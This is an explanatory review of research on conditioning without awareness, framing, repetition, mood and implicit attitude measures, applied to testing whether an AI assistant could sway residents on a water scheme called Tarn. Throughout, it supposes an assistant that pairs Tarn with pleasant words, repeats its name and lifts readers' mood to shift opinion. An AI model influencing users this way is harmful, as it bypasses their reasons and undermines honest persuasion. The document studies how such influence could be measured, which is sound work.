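The new study had 1,478 participants, nearly all of them students, at twelve laboratories in Europe and North America. Moran and colleagues registered four ways of deciding who had noticed the pairing before collecting data. Two use open questions, such as whether the participant noticed anything systematic about which words and images appeared together. The other two use questions from Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek (2010), which describe the pattern and ask whether it occurred in the participant's session.

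| Who counts as aware | Share excluded | Effect among the rest (95% interval) | Effect among the aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule: describes both pairings correctly in the open answers | 9.2% | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.30 |
| Mentions any systematic pairing in the open answers | 31.9% | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | 0.33 |
| Says yes, the described pattern happened | 48.9% | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) | 0.24 |
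| Says yes and correctly picks which Pokémon had which partners | 28.3% | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.37 |

The original rule makes it hard for a student to count as aware. A student who writes "one of them kept coming up with nice words" has noticed half of the pattern, but she counts as unaware because she doesn't mention the other half. So does a student who noticed everything but didn't bother to write it down. Two raters also had to agree that an answer showed awareness. Under the third rule, a student who noticed nothing may count as aware, because the question suggests the pattern and may prompt her to say yes.

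Only the original rule left a statistically significant effect, and it was small. If preference scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.12 means that about 55 people in 100 lean towards the Pokémon paired with pleasant items, compared with 50 by chance. The effect is also less than half the 0.27 that Olson and Fazio first reported. If the true effect is 0.12, a typical published study of the task had about a 14% chance of reaching significance, but 48% of them did.

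In a reply printed with the study, Olson and Fazio instead concluded that it was an unqualified replication. They pointed out that the effect went in the expected direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories under their own rule, and in 10, 9 and 11 under the other three. They also noted, correctly, that the four estimates did not differ reliably from one another. An estimate of 0.12 with a confidence interval that excludes zero and an estimate of 0.05 with one that includes it can easily come from the same true effect.

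The study can fairly be called a replication of the original statistical result. It supports the original claim, that people acquired attitudes from pairings they hadn't noticed, only if the people left in the sample really hadn't noticed them. Some members of the team reanalysed the data to check this. Stahl and Corneille separated students who were fully unaware by every rule from those who were partly aware, and found no significant effect in the fully unaware group. Hussey and Hughes combined the rules into a stricter one and got an estimate close to zero.

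### How an unreliable question can create an effect

An invented example shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose 1,000 residents read replies that put Tarn beside pleasant words. Ratings of Tarn rise by 10 points among the 400 who notice the pattern and stay the same among the other 600. The standard deviation of the ratings is 20. A researcher then asks everyone what they noticed, drops those whose answers show awareness, and calculates the average rise among the rest.

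| Share of the 400 noticers that the question identifies | People left in the sample | Noticers among them | Average rise | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 900 | 300 | 3.3 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 800 | 200 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 680 | 80 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the question identifies half of the people who noticed the pairing, the researcher finds a rise of 2.5 points in her "unaware" sample, which would be statistically significant with a control group of 800. She would report that Tarn gained favour among people who noticed nothing, although none of them changed their minds. Recruiting more residents would make the problem worse by narrowing the confidence interval around the wrong number.

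The results of the surveillance task resemble this table. Suppose a third of the students noticed the pairings and showed an effect of 0.35, while the rest showed none. The original rule removed about 9 students in every 100, which would leave 24 noticers among the remaining 91 and an average effect of about 0.09. That is well inside the interval that Moran and colleagues found. The data give no reason to look for another cause, though this doesn't prove that noticers produced the whole effect.

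The opposite error is also possible, and Olson and Fazio raised it in their reply. Suppose pairing works on the 600 residents who didn't notice it, and raises their average rating of Tarn from a neutral 50 to 54. About 58% of them, or 348 people, then rate Tarn above 50. The researcher asks whether Tarn appeared with pleasant or unpleasant words. None of them knows, so each guesses based on how they feel about Tarn. The 348 who like Tarn answer "pleasant", which is correct, so the researcher removes them as aware of the pairing. The remaining 252 all rate Tarn at 50 or below, so a real effect of +4 points looks like an effect in reverse.

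Psychologists call this kind of guess the affect-as-information heuristic. It makes strict rules about awareness as risky as lenient ones. A "don't remember" button doesn't wholly prevent it. In two of their experiments, Stahl and colleagues included faces that had never appeared with any picture. Participants sometimes claimed to remember a picture anyway, and in over 70% of those cases the tone they "remembered" matched what they had thought of the face beforehand. There were only a few dozen such answers, all from people who could have said they didn't remember.

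### Asking about each pair separately

Classifying each person as "aware" or "unaware" is crude, because someone who has seen twenty brand names with twenty pictures will remember some of the pairs and not others. Pleyers and colleagues (2007) therefore compared pairs within the same person. They found that pairing a brand name with a pleasant or unpleasant picture changed how much participants liked the brand only when they could remember which picture went with it. Stahl, Unkelbach and Corneille (2009) refined the method and found that participants didn't need to remember the particular picture, as long as they knew whether it had been pleasant or unpleasant.

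Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek reached a similar conclusion with large samples, though they compared people instead of pairs. For some years the case against unnoticed conditioning looked nearly settled. But in a few of the studies that compared pairs, when people got a partner's tone wrong, they sometimes preferred the names with unpleasant partners, a reversal that no theory of conditioning predicts.

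Ingendahl and colleagues suspected a flaw in the measure of awareness. Researchers classify a picture as pleasant or unpleasant by how most people rate it, but some participants disagree. For example, a participant who keeps pet snakes might see the invented brand name "Soledan" beside a python, which the researchers have classified as unpleasant. She remembers the pair, and she comes to like Soledan because she likes the python. When asked about the picture shown with Soledan, she answers that it was pleasant. The researchers mark her answer wrong and record her as unaware of the pair. Because they classified the python as unpleasant, they then count her conscious liking for Soledan as a reversed effect without awareness.

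In Ingendahl and colleagues' first experiment, with 100 people and fairly mild pictures, participants disagreed with the standard classification for nearly a third of the pictures. Scoring memories against that classification gave an effect of −0.53 standard deviations for "unaware" pairs. Scoring each memory against the participant's own view of the picture reduced the effect to −0.12, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect for "aware" pairs also fell, from 0.75 to 0.36, but remained clear.

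The correction didn't always work as well. In the fourth experiment, they chose pictures that nearly everyone agreed about and showed each pair only once, so that few people would remember much. The effect for unaware pairs was still −0.31 after correction. Disagreement about the pictures could hardly explain this, so they attributed it to people guessing from their own liking, and a simulation showed that such guessing would produce the pattern.

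None of the four experiments by Ingendahl and colleagues, with about 500 people in total, showed a positive effect for unaware pairs. But their simulations also weaken the older null results. In the simulations, pairing worked just as strongly without awareness as with it, and people were aware of most pairs. If participants disagreed with the standard classification of only 5 to 7% of the pictures, the measured effect for unaware pairs dropped to zero. In the published experiments they checked, this rate of disagreement ranged from 1.5% to 19%. A researcher using this measure could therefore have missed a considerable unaware effect, and Ingendahl and colleagues advise against using it to estimate one.

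### Targets on screen for a fiftieth of a second

Researchers can also prevent awareness by flashing the target too briefly for people to see it. People then can't know what it was paired with, so the researcher doesn't have to rely on what they say afterwards. Many earlier studies instead flashed the pleasant or unpleasant stimulus and left the target in plain view. But people may pick up the emotional tone of a word or picture even from a very short glimpse, and could then consciously connect it with the target.

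Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017), in *Subliminal influence on preferences?*, closed this loophole by flashing the targets and pairing them with sounds. Participants could look at a target while hearing a pleasant or unpleasant sound, which should make it easier both for automatic links to form and for feelings about the sound to be misplaced onto the target. In the first experiment, the targets were grey drawings of cars, each shown for either 17 milliseconds or one second between masking patterns.

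Among participants who rated the cars straight after the pairings, the sounds affected liking for cars they had seen for a second (d = 0.47), but the effect for cars shown for 17 milliseconds was 0.12 and not significant. A second experiment used Pokémon and musical tones, and its analysis included only 37 people. The effect was 0.66 for targets shown for a second, 0.06 at 20 milliseconds and −0.04 at 30.

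In both experiments, participants had to pick out the target they had just seen after each trial. Heycke and colleagues worried that this task made people think analytically and disrupted automatic processes. In their preregistered third experiment, they replaced it with a simple lookout task like the one Olson and Fazio had used. This time, targets shown for 20 milliseconds produced a small effect of 0.24 (interval 0.06 to 0.41) among the 125 people who rated the targets first. Another group, who had to choose between two targets, did not favor the ones paired with something pleasant (d = 0.03), although their choices did follow the pairings when targets were shown for a second.

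The small effect on ratings also depended on who was excluded. Heycke and colleagues had left out everyone who knew any of the Pokémon very well. They then put back 12 people who knew only Pokémon from the one-second condition that well, which shouldn't have affected ratings of the flashed ones. The effect fell to 0.17 and the evidence became inconclusive.

The flashed targets were also not completely invisible. In the second experiment, people identified targets shown for 20 milliseconds 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They would score about that well if they saw the target clearly on about 27% of trials and guessed on the rest. The third experiment used the targets that had been hardest to see, but people still identified them more often than chance. The whole effect could therefore have come from a few participants who consciously saw a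 few of the targets. Experiments that interfered with awareness in other ways, such as by adding a demanding second task or showing pictures at the edge of vision, have also produced no consistent evidence of unnoticed conditioning.

### The case for a small unaware effect

The best evidence on the other side comes from Mandy Hütter, Steven Sweldens and colleagues. In 2012 they published a method that avoids the problem of people guessing from their own liking by making use of that liking. Participants see a target and press "pleasant" or "unpleasant". If they remember whether it was paired with pleasant or unpleasant things, they report that. If they don't, they report how they feel about the target itself. A second group follows the same instructions, except that when they don't remember, they must report the opposite of how they feel.

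Call the share of targets that people remember *m*. Among the rest, call the share where the pairing has shaped their liking anyway *a*. For the remaining targets, assume that their answers are as likely to match the pairing as not. The chance that an answer matches the pairing is then:

First group: m + (1 − m)a + (1 − m)(1 − a)/2

Second group: m + (1 − m)(1 − a)/2

Memory and luck help both groups equally, so the groups differ only because of liking without memory, by (1 − m)a. If m is 0.4 and a is 0.07, the first group's answers match the pairing 72.1% of the time and the second group's 67.9%. A researcher can therefore detect an effect that doesn't depend on memory without knowing which answers came from memory and which from feeling.

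The value of 0.07 is realistic. In a meta-analysis of 12 studies that used this method, Stahl and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.07, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.11. In an experiment with 24 targets, this is about one target per person. The estimate was clearly above zero in five of the studies but not in the other seven, and nobody knows why the results differed.

Hütter and colleagues also base an argument on a second test a day later, when the contribution of memory had shrunk but the contribution of liking without memory had held steady. If liking without memory were actually a form of memory, one would expect both contributions to shrink.

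However, Hütter and De Houwer later showed that the estimates depend on how sure people need to be before they say they remember. A cautious participant who half remembers that an item was paired with something pleasant may report her feelings instead, and the method then counts her partial memory as conditioning without memory. The finding about instructions is just as much of a problem. If merely describing the pairings produces the same sign of "memory-free" liking, the sign doesn't show that a link formed automatically from seeing two things together.

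Stahl and colleagues redesigned the method to give participants two sets of "pleasant" and "unpleasant" buttons. Participants use the upper set to report the partner's tone if they feel they remember it, and the lower set to report their own feelings about the target if they don't. Nobody has to reverse an answer, and the researchers can see which kind of answer each person gives for each target.

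In the third and simplest experiment, the 67 people who used these buttons said they remembered a face's partner in 44% of cases, and about three-quarters of those answers were right. For the other faces they reported their feelings, and 749 of these 1,499 answers matched the pairing, almost exactly half. Stahl and colleagues calculated that the data favoured no effect over a plausible range of small to moderate effects by about 16 to 1. The two earlier experiments also showed no effect when people did not feel that they remembered, though the first was too small to count as evidence against an effect.

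One of their results leaves some possibility that pairing works on people who do not notice it. A separate group could report that they remembered, had a gut feeling, or were guessing at random. They rated the faces on a continuous scale, which can pick up smaller differences than a pair of buttons. Their ratings followed the pairings when they remembered and, more weakly, when they had a gut feeling, but not when they were guessing. The results for gut feelings were unclear in another group, who answered the memory questions and rated the faces in separate tasks. A gut feeling may be a faint memory or something else, and this experiment could not distinguish between the two.

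Defenders of misattribution can still object that most of these experiments used the wrong conditions, but at least two used conditions that should favor it. People should mistake the source of a feeling most easily when the two stimuli appear together, the partner is only mildly pleasant, and the target has many different partners instead of one. The twelve-laboratory study met these conditions on Olson and Fazio's advice. In one of their experiments, Ingendahl and colleagues also paired each brand name with five different mild pictures, shown side by side with the name, and found no positive unaware effect there either. Misattribution also implies that mild partners should produce stronger conditioning than intense ones, but Stahl and colleagues cite further work that looked for this difference and didn't find it.

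On balance, pairing seems to work mainly on people who notice it and still remember, when they give their opinion, whether the thing they are judging was paired with something good or bad. A small effect on people who don't remember is possible, but it has been hard to establish even under laboratory conditions designed to favour it.

### Noticing is not the same as having a reason

The propositional account does describe a sort of inference, but "Tarn keeps turning up with nice things, so I like it" is not an argument about water prices. A resident could list every loaf of fresh bread that the assistant has mentioned beside Tarn and still not know who would pay more. She may have drawn a conclusion from the pairing without considering any reason for or against the scheme. She also can't tell, just from noticing the pairing, whether the assistant's warmth is evidence that Tarn is a good scheme.

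A person may notice the pairing without noticing its influence. In these experiments, researchers ask participants which things appeared together, but hardly ever ask whether they think the pairing changed their opinion. Someone might remember every pairing and still sincerely deny being influenced. This distinction matters for Article 5 of the AI Act because the European Commission's guidelines cover people who are unaware of an influence as well as those who are unaware of the stimulus itself.

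Nearly all measures of awareness are taken after the pairings, often several minutes later, so they record what people still remember rather than what they noticed at the time. A resident might think in June, "There it goes again, plugging Tarn," and have forgotten it when the consultation opens in September. A researcher who questioned her then would class her as unaware, although she could have objected in June. By September she can no longer allow for the source of her impression. The results with two sets of buttons suggest that the impression should be weak once the memory has gone, but those participants had looked at faces for a few minutes rather than hearing about them in conversation for months.

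Asking users "Did you notice anything?" is therefore a poor way to test whether an assistant influences them by association. If most users say yes, that doesn't show that the assistant persuaded them with reasons, nor does a no show that anything happened outside their awareness. A tester who excludes everyone who noticed also discards the people on whom pairing has its clearest effect.

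## Experiments on framing, repetition and mood

An assistant can also make Tarn look good by picking the more flattering of two accurate descriptions, mentioning the scheme so often that its name becomes familiar, or cheering the reader up before raising the subject. Most framing experiments use sentences or whole paragraphs, which can contain reasons, so any change in attitude may come from argument rather than association.

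### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Equivalence framing gives the same facts in different words, as in the two ways of counting the households that would pay more under Tarn. A reader can work out either version from the other. Emphasis framing stresses different aspects of the matter. One reply might focus on the reservoir in August and another on the bills of a family of six. Both could be accurate, but a reader couldn't work out one from the other, so if emphasis changes her opinion, that may simply be because she learned something new.

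Equivalence framing looks like the purer test of presentation, and its effects can be large. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Not allowing something is more or less the same as forbidding it, although "forbid" may suggest passing a new law. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated Rugg's experiment and others with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The gap between "allow" and "forbid" was d = 1.96, about three times the original 0.65.

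### The disease problem

The best-known framing experiment is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 chose between the same outcomes described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Of the students who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths.

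Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. People judge each outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, and each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the value of saving lives grows with the square root of their number:

Saving 200 for certain: √200 ≈ 14.1

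A one-third chance of saving 600: √600 / 3 ≈ 8.2

The certain option wins. Now apply the same curve to deaths:

400 certain deaths: −√400 = −20

A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths: −(2/3) × √600 ≈ −16.3

This time the gamble is less bad. The word "saved" invites people to start from 600 deaths and count upwards, while "die" invites them to start from 600 living people and count down. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which the example leaves alone.)

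The framing effect replicates well but is smaller than first reported. Klein and colleagues found d = 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), against 1.13 in the original, or a gap of roughly 29 percentage points between the two framings instead of 50. The effect was significant in 86% of the samples and hardly varied between countries, or between laboratory and online participants. In one of the *Commentaries and Rejoinder on Klein et al.* (2014), critics replied that repeating a single story in many places does little to show that the effect extends to other stories. The disease problem measures a choice between certainty and risk. A student who gambles after reading about deaths hasn't necessarily come to like anything more or less, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about attitudes.

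### Do readers take the two versions to mean the same thing?

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, disputes the experiment's assumption that "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. In ordinary speech a number often means "at least" that many, and saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die. Anyone who reads the numbers that way has a good reason to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

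Mandel tested the idea with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked participants how they had understood the number. "At least" was the answer of 64%, while 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least". However, Mandel asked after participants had made their choice, so some may have given the reading that justified it.

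A more direct check is to write "exactly" into the options. This seemed to shrink the framing effect in an earlier experiment by Mandel, but with only about 38 people in each condition, the reduction could easily have been due to chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure in *"Exactly"* (2013) with about 98 people in each condition and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years and had found the same result.

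| Experiment | Wording | Chose the certain option: lives saved | Chose the certain option: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Original | 72% | 22% |
| Mandel | Original | 58% | 26% |
| Mandel | With "exactly" | 59% | 43% |
| Simonsohn's classes, two years combined (250 students) | With "exactly" | 63% | 25% |

Another of Mandel's results does not depend on the word "exactly". When the options stated both outcomes ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), only 24% of participants read the number as a minimum, and the framing effect disappeared. But this wording gives every reader the good and bad news together, which might weaken the effect even if nobody had misread the number. Misreading probably contributes to the framing effect but is unlikely to explain all of it.

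### What a speaker's wording gives away

Two descriptions can give the same numbers and still hint at different things. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, introduced the condition of information equivalence, which frames meet only if the choice between them gives no such hints. They argue that framing effects are evidence of irrationality only when the frames meet this condition, and many don't. Speakers tend to describe a thing by whatever has increased relative to some reference point, so they are more likely to call a glass "half full" if it was empty a minute ago. Similarly, a surgeon who quotes a survival rate rather than a mortality rate may be hinting that survival is better than usual.

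People draw inferences even from the layout of a questionnaire. Klein and colleagues asked participants how much television they watched each day, with answers that ran either from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours" or from "up to two and a half hours" upward. People given the higher range were more likely to report watching over two and a half hours (d = 0.49). The usual explanation is that they took the range as a guide to what is normal.

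Grammar can also imply something a sentence doesn't state. "Girls are as good as boys at maths" asserts equality, but it can leave people thinking that boys have more natural ability, because it makes boys the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that readers may reach this conclusion by working out the sentence's implicit message. In a wide review, *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) treat framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information, though they accept that emotion is also involved.

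Not every framing effect seems to be a sensible response to a hint from the speaker. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the sums already added up, all of them chose the better one. No hint from the speaker could make it sensible to give up the $10. People had failed to combine two choices that were presented separately, which is a fault in reasoning but doesn't involve pleasant or unpleasant associations.

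### Emphasis and the weighing of considerations

Political scientists mostly study emphasis framing, and many of them explain it by the weight people give to each consideration. Suppose a resident believes that Tarn would help the reservoir, an effect she rates at +4, and hurt large families, an effect she rates at −3. If she weighs the two equally, her attitude is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5. After reading an article about the reservoir, she might give that effect a weight of 0.7, which would make her attitude 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9. Her attitude would rise by 1.4 points without any change in her beliefs about Tarn.

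Whether this bypasses her reasons is debatable. She is still judging the scheme by things that matter, but an editor has settled how much each one counts by choosing the subject. Real emphasis frames also tend to include facts that some readers didn't know. In a 2015 working paper, Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus tried to separate the effect of a frame's emphasis from the effect of its information, and concluded that the information changes opinions more.

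*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing. It found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions (by convention, a d of about 0.5 is medium and 0.2 is small), but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. The weighting account would predict this, since an opposing frame brings the neglected consideration back to mind. A resident who follows the Tarn debate in the local paper will come across opposing frames, but one who only asks her assistant might not.

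### Crime as a beast or a virus

A metaphor seems able to change the feeling of a text without changing its facts. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had people read a short report about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. One version began by calling crime a beast ravaging the city, and the other called it a virus. The two were otherwise identical, including the figure of 55,000 incidents a year. Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to propose policing and punishment, while readers of the "virus" version were more likely to propose social reform.

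The metaphor had no such effect when it came at the end of the report. This is hard to explain by association alone, because the unpleasant word still appeared, close to the moment of decision. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor works by shaping how people understand the sentences that follow it. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), they reported that very few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and that those who had forgotten it were influenced just as much as those who remembered it. As with pairings, though, participants who later forgot the word may still have noticed it at the time.

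Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments, the first in Dutch and the rest in English. They added a version that called crime a "problem" and, in two of the experiments, asked people for their preferences before they read anything. They scored each person from 0 (both favourite policies were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement). In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, with increases for every version. In the fourth, which had 1,026 participants and enough statistical power to detect a small effect, the averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The metaphor made no detectable difference. Reading about crime did make people want more enforcement, which the researchers could detect only because they had also asked for preferences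 beforehand.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the scoring was at fault. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch schemes, one of the five policies, as enforcement, but by 2014 people rated them as closer to reform. With that policy reclassified, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers in the combined data chose enforcement, a difference in the predicted direction. Under the old scoring, "virus" readers in the same data had chosen enforcement more often than "beast" readers.

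The reclassification had some justification, since Thibodeau and Boroditsky based it on fresh ratings. But the 4.4-point gap is not statistically significant when the two groups are simply compared. It became significant only in a model that also allowed for politics, age and sex, and the model's estimates imply an effect among women and almost none among men. Their new experiment avoided the disputed policy by offering only police patrols or school reform. Among "beast" readers, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of "virus" readers, a d of about 0.15. They reported this as significant because more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives a p-value of about 0.08, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. If a one-word metaphor does shift opinion about crime, the shift is a few points. Party loyalty matters far more, since 70.7% of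 Republicans in that experiment chose patrols, compared with 48.8% of Democrats.

A metaphor also has content. Calling crime a virus suggests that it spreads and has treatable causes, which is a compressed argument by analogy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also say that the "problem" version differs from the metaphors in meaning, vividness and emotional force at once.

### Repetition

Repetition can change attitudes with less content than a metaphor. People tend to like something more simply because they have encountered it often. This is called the mere exposure effect, and pairing experiments have to control for it. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers, some only once or twice and others up to 25 times, and found that they generally preferred what they had seen more. Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments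 put the average correlation between exposure and liking at 0.26, equivalent to a d of about 0.54. However, liking tends to level off and then fall as people get bored, and repetition does little to make people like something they disliked from the start.

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a statement true more often if they have read it before, apparently because it is easier to take in the second time and they mistake that ease for a sign of accuracy. Alice Dechêne and colleagues combined 51 studies in 2010 and found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, with an effect size of about d = 0.49. In 2020, Nadia Brashier and colleagues reported that asking people to judge whether each statement was true when they first read it prevented the effect, provided they knew the relevant facts.

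The two effects need separate measures. An assistant that keeps mentioning "Tarn week" may make the name more likeable, whereas one that keeps repeating "Tarn will cut leaks by a third" may make a factual claim more believable. A resident persuaded by the repeated claim has a reason for supporting Tarn and could state it, but she has no more evidence for that claim than she had after first reading it. Repetition can be evidence when it comes from several independent people, but an assistant that repeats a claim ten times is still one source.

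### Mood and background cues

The misattribution account of conditioning holds that people mistake the source of a feeling. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore made a related but broader proposal that people use their current feelings as information, in effect asking themselves "How do I feel about it?" In their 1983 study, interviewers telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, but not if the interviewer had begun by asking about the weather. They seemed to stop treating their mood as information about their lives once they had noticed a likely cause for it.

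The weather finding has not held up well. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless examined survey answers from more than a million Americans in 2013 and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. Mood could still influence other judgements. People know a great deal about their own lives, and a passing feeling might matter more when they judge an unfamiliar water scheme. But the evidence that the sunshine in the lakeside message would affect readers' judgements is weaker than the weather finding's fame suggests.

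The effects of other background cues have also failed to replicate. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people guessed the time of day in four photographs, two of which contained an American flag for some participants. In the original experiment, the flag made people's political views more conservative (d = 0.50), but it had almost no effect in the American replication samples (d = 0.03). A faint picture of banknotes behind a questionnaire had originally increased support for the existing social system (d = 0.80), but it did not in the replication (d = −0.02).

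One cue that did work was the name attached to a quotation. People agreed more with the remark that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing" when Klein and colleagues attributed it to George Washington than when they attributed it to Osama bin Laden (d = 0.32). The wording was the same, so association with the speaker could explain the difference, but the name plausibly also changed what readers took "a little rebellion" to mean.

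### Which effects a test could isolate in text

Repetition is probably the easiest of the three to isolate. A tester can have an assistant mention the scheme Tarn ten times and the scheme Velm once, in sentences that give no information about either, and swap the names for half the readers. If readers came to like the more frequently mentioned scheme more, the change would be hard to attribute to reasons, although some may take frequent mention as a sign that a scheme is important. Repeating one claim word for word can just as easily produce illusory truth, in which people find a claim more believable because they have seen it before, but the resulting attitude is based on the claim.

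An experiment could also, in principle, separate the effect of mood from that of information. The assistant would tell a cheerful or gloomy story that had nothing to do with water, then bring up Tarn in the same words whichever story it told. But the effect may be too small to detect.

Equivalence frames keep the stated facts the same but can still reveal the speaker's opinion, so a tester would need to ask readers both what they now believe about the bills and how they feel about the scheme. Metaphors, named sources and changes of emphasis also convey information. If attitudes shift after any of these, the cause could be association, new beliefs or a change in how readers rank the reasons they already had, and a single rating of Tarn cannot distinguish between these causes.

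## Whether implicit measures can detect a changed attitude

Ratings of Tarn are open to demand effects. An implicit measure doesn't ask for an opinion, so it seems a promising way to find out whether an assistant has changed one. Psychologists have used these measures for decades, mostly to study racial prejudice, but still disagree about what the scores mean.

Part of the disagreement is over the word "implicit". Some psychologists use it for mental processes that are automatic or unconscious. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, use it only to describe how an attitude is measured, because an indirect test need not reveal anything unconscious. For example, a researcher may infer a participant's dislike of Tarn from her response speed, but the participant may already be aware of it. *Implicit?*, a long review of attitude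 research, recommends dropping the word.

### The seven blocks of an Implicit Association Test

Suppose a researcher wants to compare attitudes to Tarn with attitudes to Velm, a rival scheme. The participant sees category names in the top corners of a computer screen and one item at a time in the middle. Each item is a logo or slogan from one of the schemes, or a word such as "joy" or "rotten". She sorts it with a left or right key as fast as she can without making mistakes. The trial numbers below come from the data that Cummins and Hussey (2025) analysed in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*.

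| Block | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tarn | Velm | 20 |
| 2 | Pleasant | Unpleasant | 20 |
| 3 | Tarn or pleasant | Velm or unpleasant | 20 |
| 4 | Tarn or pleasant | Velm or unpleasant | 40 |
| 5 | Velm | Tarn | 20 |
| 6 | Velm or pleasant | Tarn or unpleasant | 20 |
| 7 | Velm or pleasant | Tarn or unpleasant | 40 |

Blocks 1, 2 and 5 are practice. If the participant prefers Tarn, she should find blocks 3 and 4 easier than blocks 6 and 7, because in the earlier blocks each key goes with things she feels the same way about. Half the participants do the two combinations in the opposite order, since getting used to one can slow people down on the other.

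Greenwald and colleagues recommend at least three examples of each category, all easy to sort. This is simple for flowers and insects but awkward for a new water scheme, which may have little more than a name and a logo.

### Calculating a D score

The score compares the participant's average speed in the two combinations:

D = (mean time with Tarn and unpleasant together − mean time with Tarn and pleasant together) / standard deviation of her response times

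The standard method calculates D separately for the longer blocks (4 and 7) and the shorter ones (3 and 6), then averages the results. Suppose that in the longer blocks she takes 800 milliseconds on average when Tarn shares a key with unpleasant words and 700 when it shares one with pleasant words, with a standard deviation of 250. Then D = 100/250 = 0.40. If she takes 840 and 780 milliseconds in the shorter blocks, with a standard deviation of 300, then D = 60/300 = 0.20. Her final score is the average, 0.30.

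Dividing by each person's own standard deviation lets researchers compare fast and slow people. Someone who takes 1,600 and 1,400 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 500, also gets 0.40. The scoring rules drop any trial longer than 10 seconds, along with anyone who answers more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since they are probably just hitting keys.

D, which is easy to confuse with Cohen's d, describes one person and is scaled by the spread of her own response times. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the spread between people. If readers of the lakeside message have an average D of 0.18, a control group averages 0.10, and D scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, then Cohen's d is (0.18 − 0.10)/0.4 = 0.2.

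### Evaluative priming and the Affect Misattribution Procedure

In evaluative priming, the participant briefly sees a name before each word she has to classify as good or bad. If she likes Tarn, seeing its name should speed up her response to "wonderful" and slow her response to "horrible". Suppose that after "Tarn" she takes 600 milliseconds to classify good words and 630 to classify bad ones, while after "Velm" she takes 615 for both. Her score is 30 milliseconds in Tarn's favour. A difference this small is hard to detect when her times vary by hundreds of milliseconds from one trial to the next.

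The Affect Misattribution Procedure measures judgements instead of speed. A name flashes up, followed by something ambiguous, typically a Chinese character that the participant can't read. She says whether the character is pleasant or unpleasant and tries to ignore the name. If she calls 60% of characters pleasant after "Tarn" and 48% after "Velm", her score is the difference, 12 percentage points. The usual explanation is that she mistakes her reaction to the name for a reaction to the character. *Watch the target! Effects in the affective misattribution procedure become weaker* reports that the effect shrinks, but doesn't disappear, when people are motivated to judge the characters accurately.

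### What a reliability of 0.5 allows

The Implicit Association Test is of little use for following changes in one person's attitude, though it might still show that attitudes changed more on average in one large group than in another. Its test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, averages 0.50 across 58 studies, according to Greenwald and colleagues. Its internal consistency, or how well different parts of a single test agree, averages 0.80 across 257 studies.

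They interpret about half of the variation in scores as stable differences between people, roughly another 30% as systematic on the day but changing between occasions, and the remaining 20% as noise. A new attitude would show up in the part that changes between occasions, so that part needn't be a defect for someone studying influence, but many other things that happened to the person that day would show up there too.

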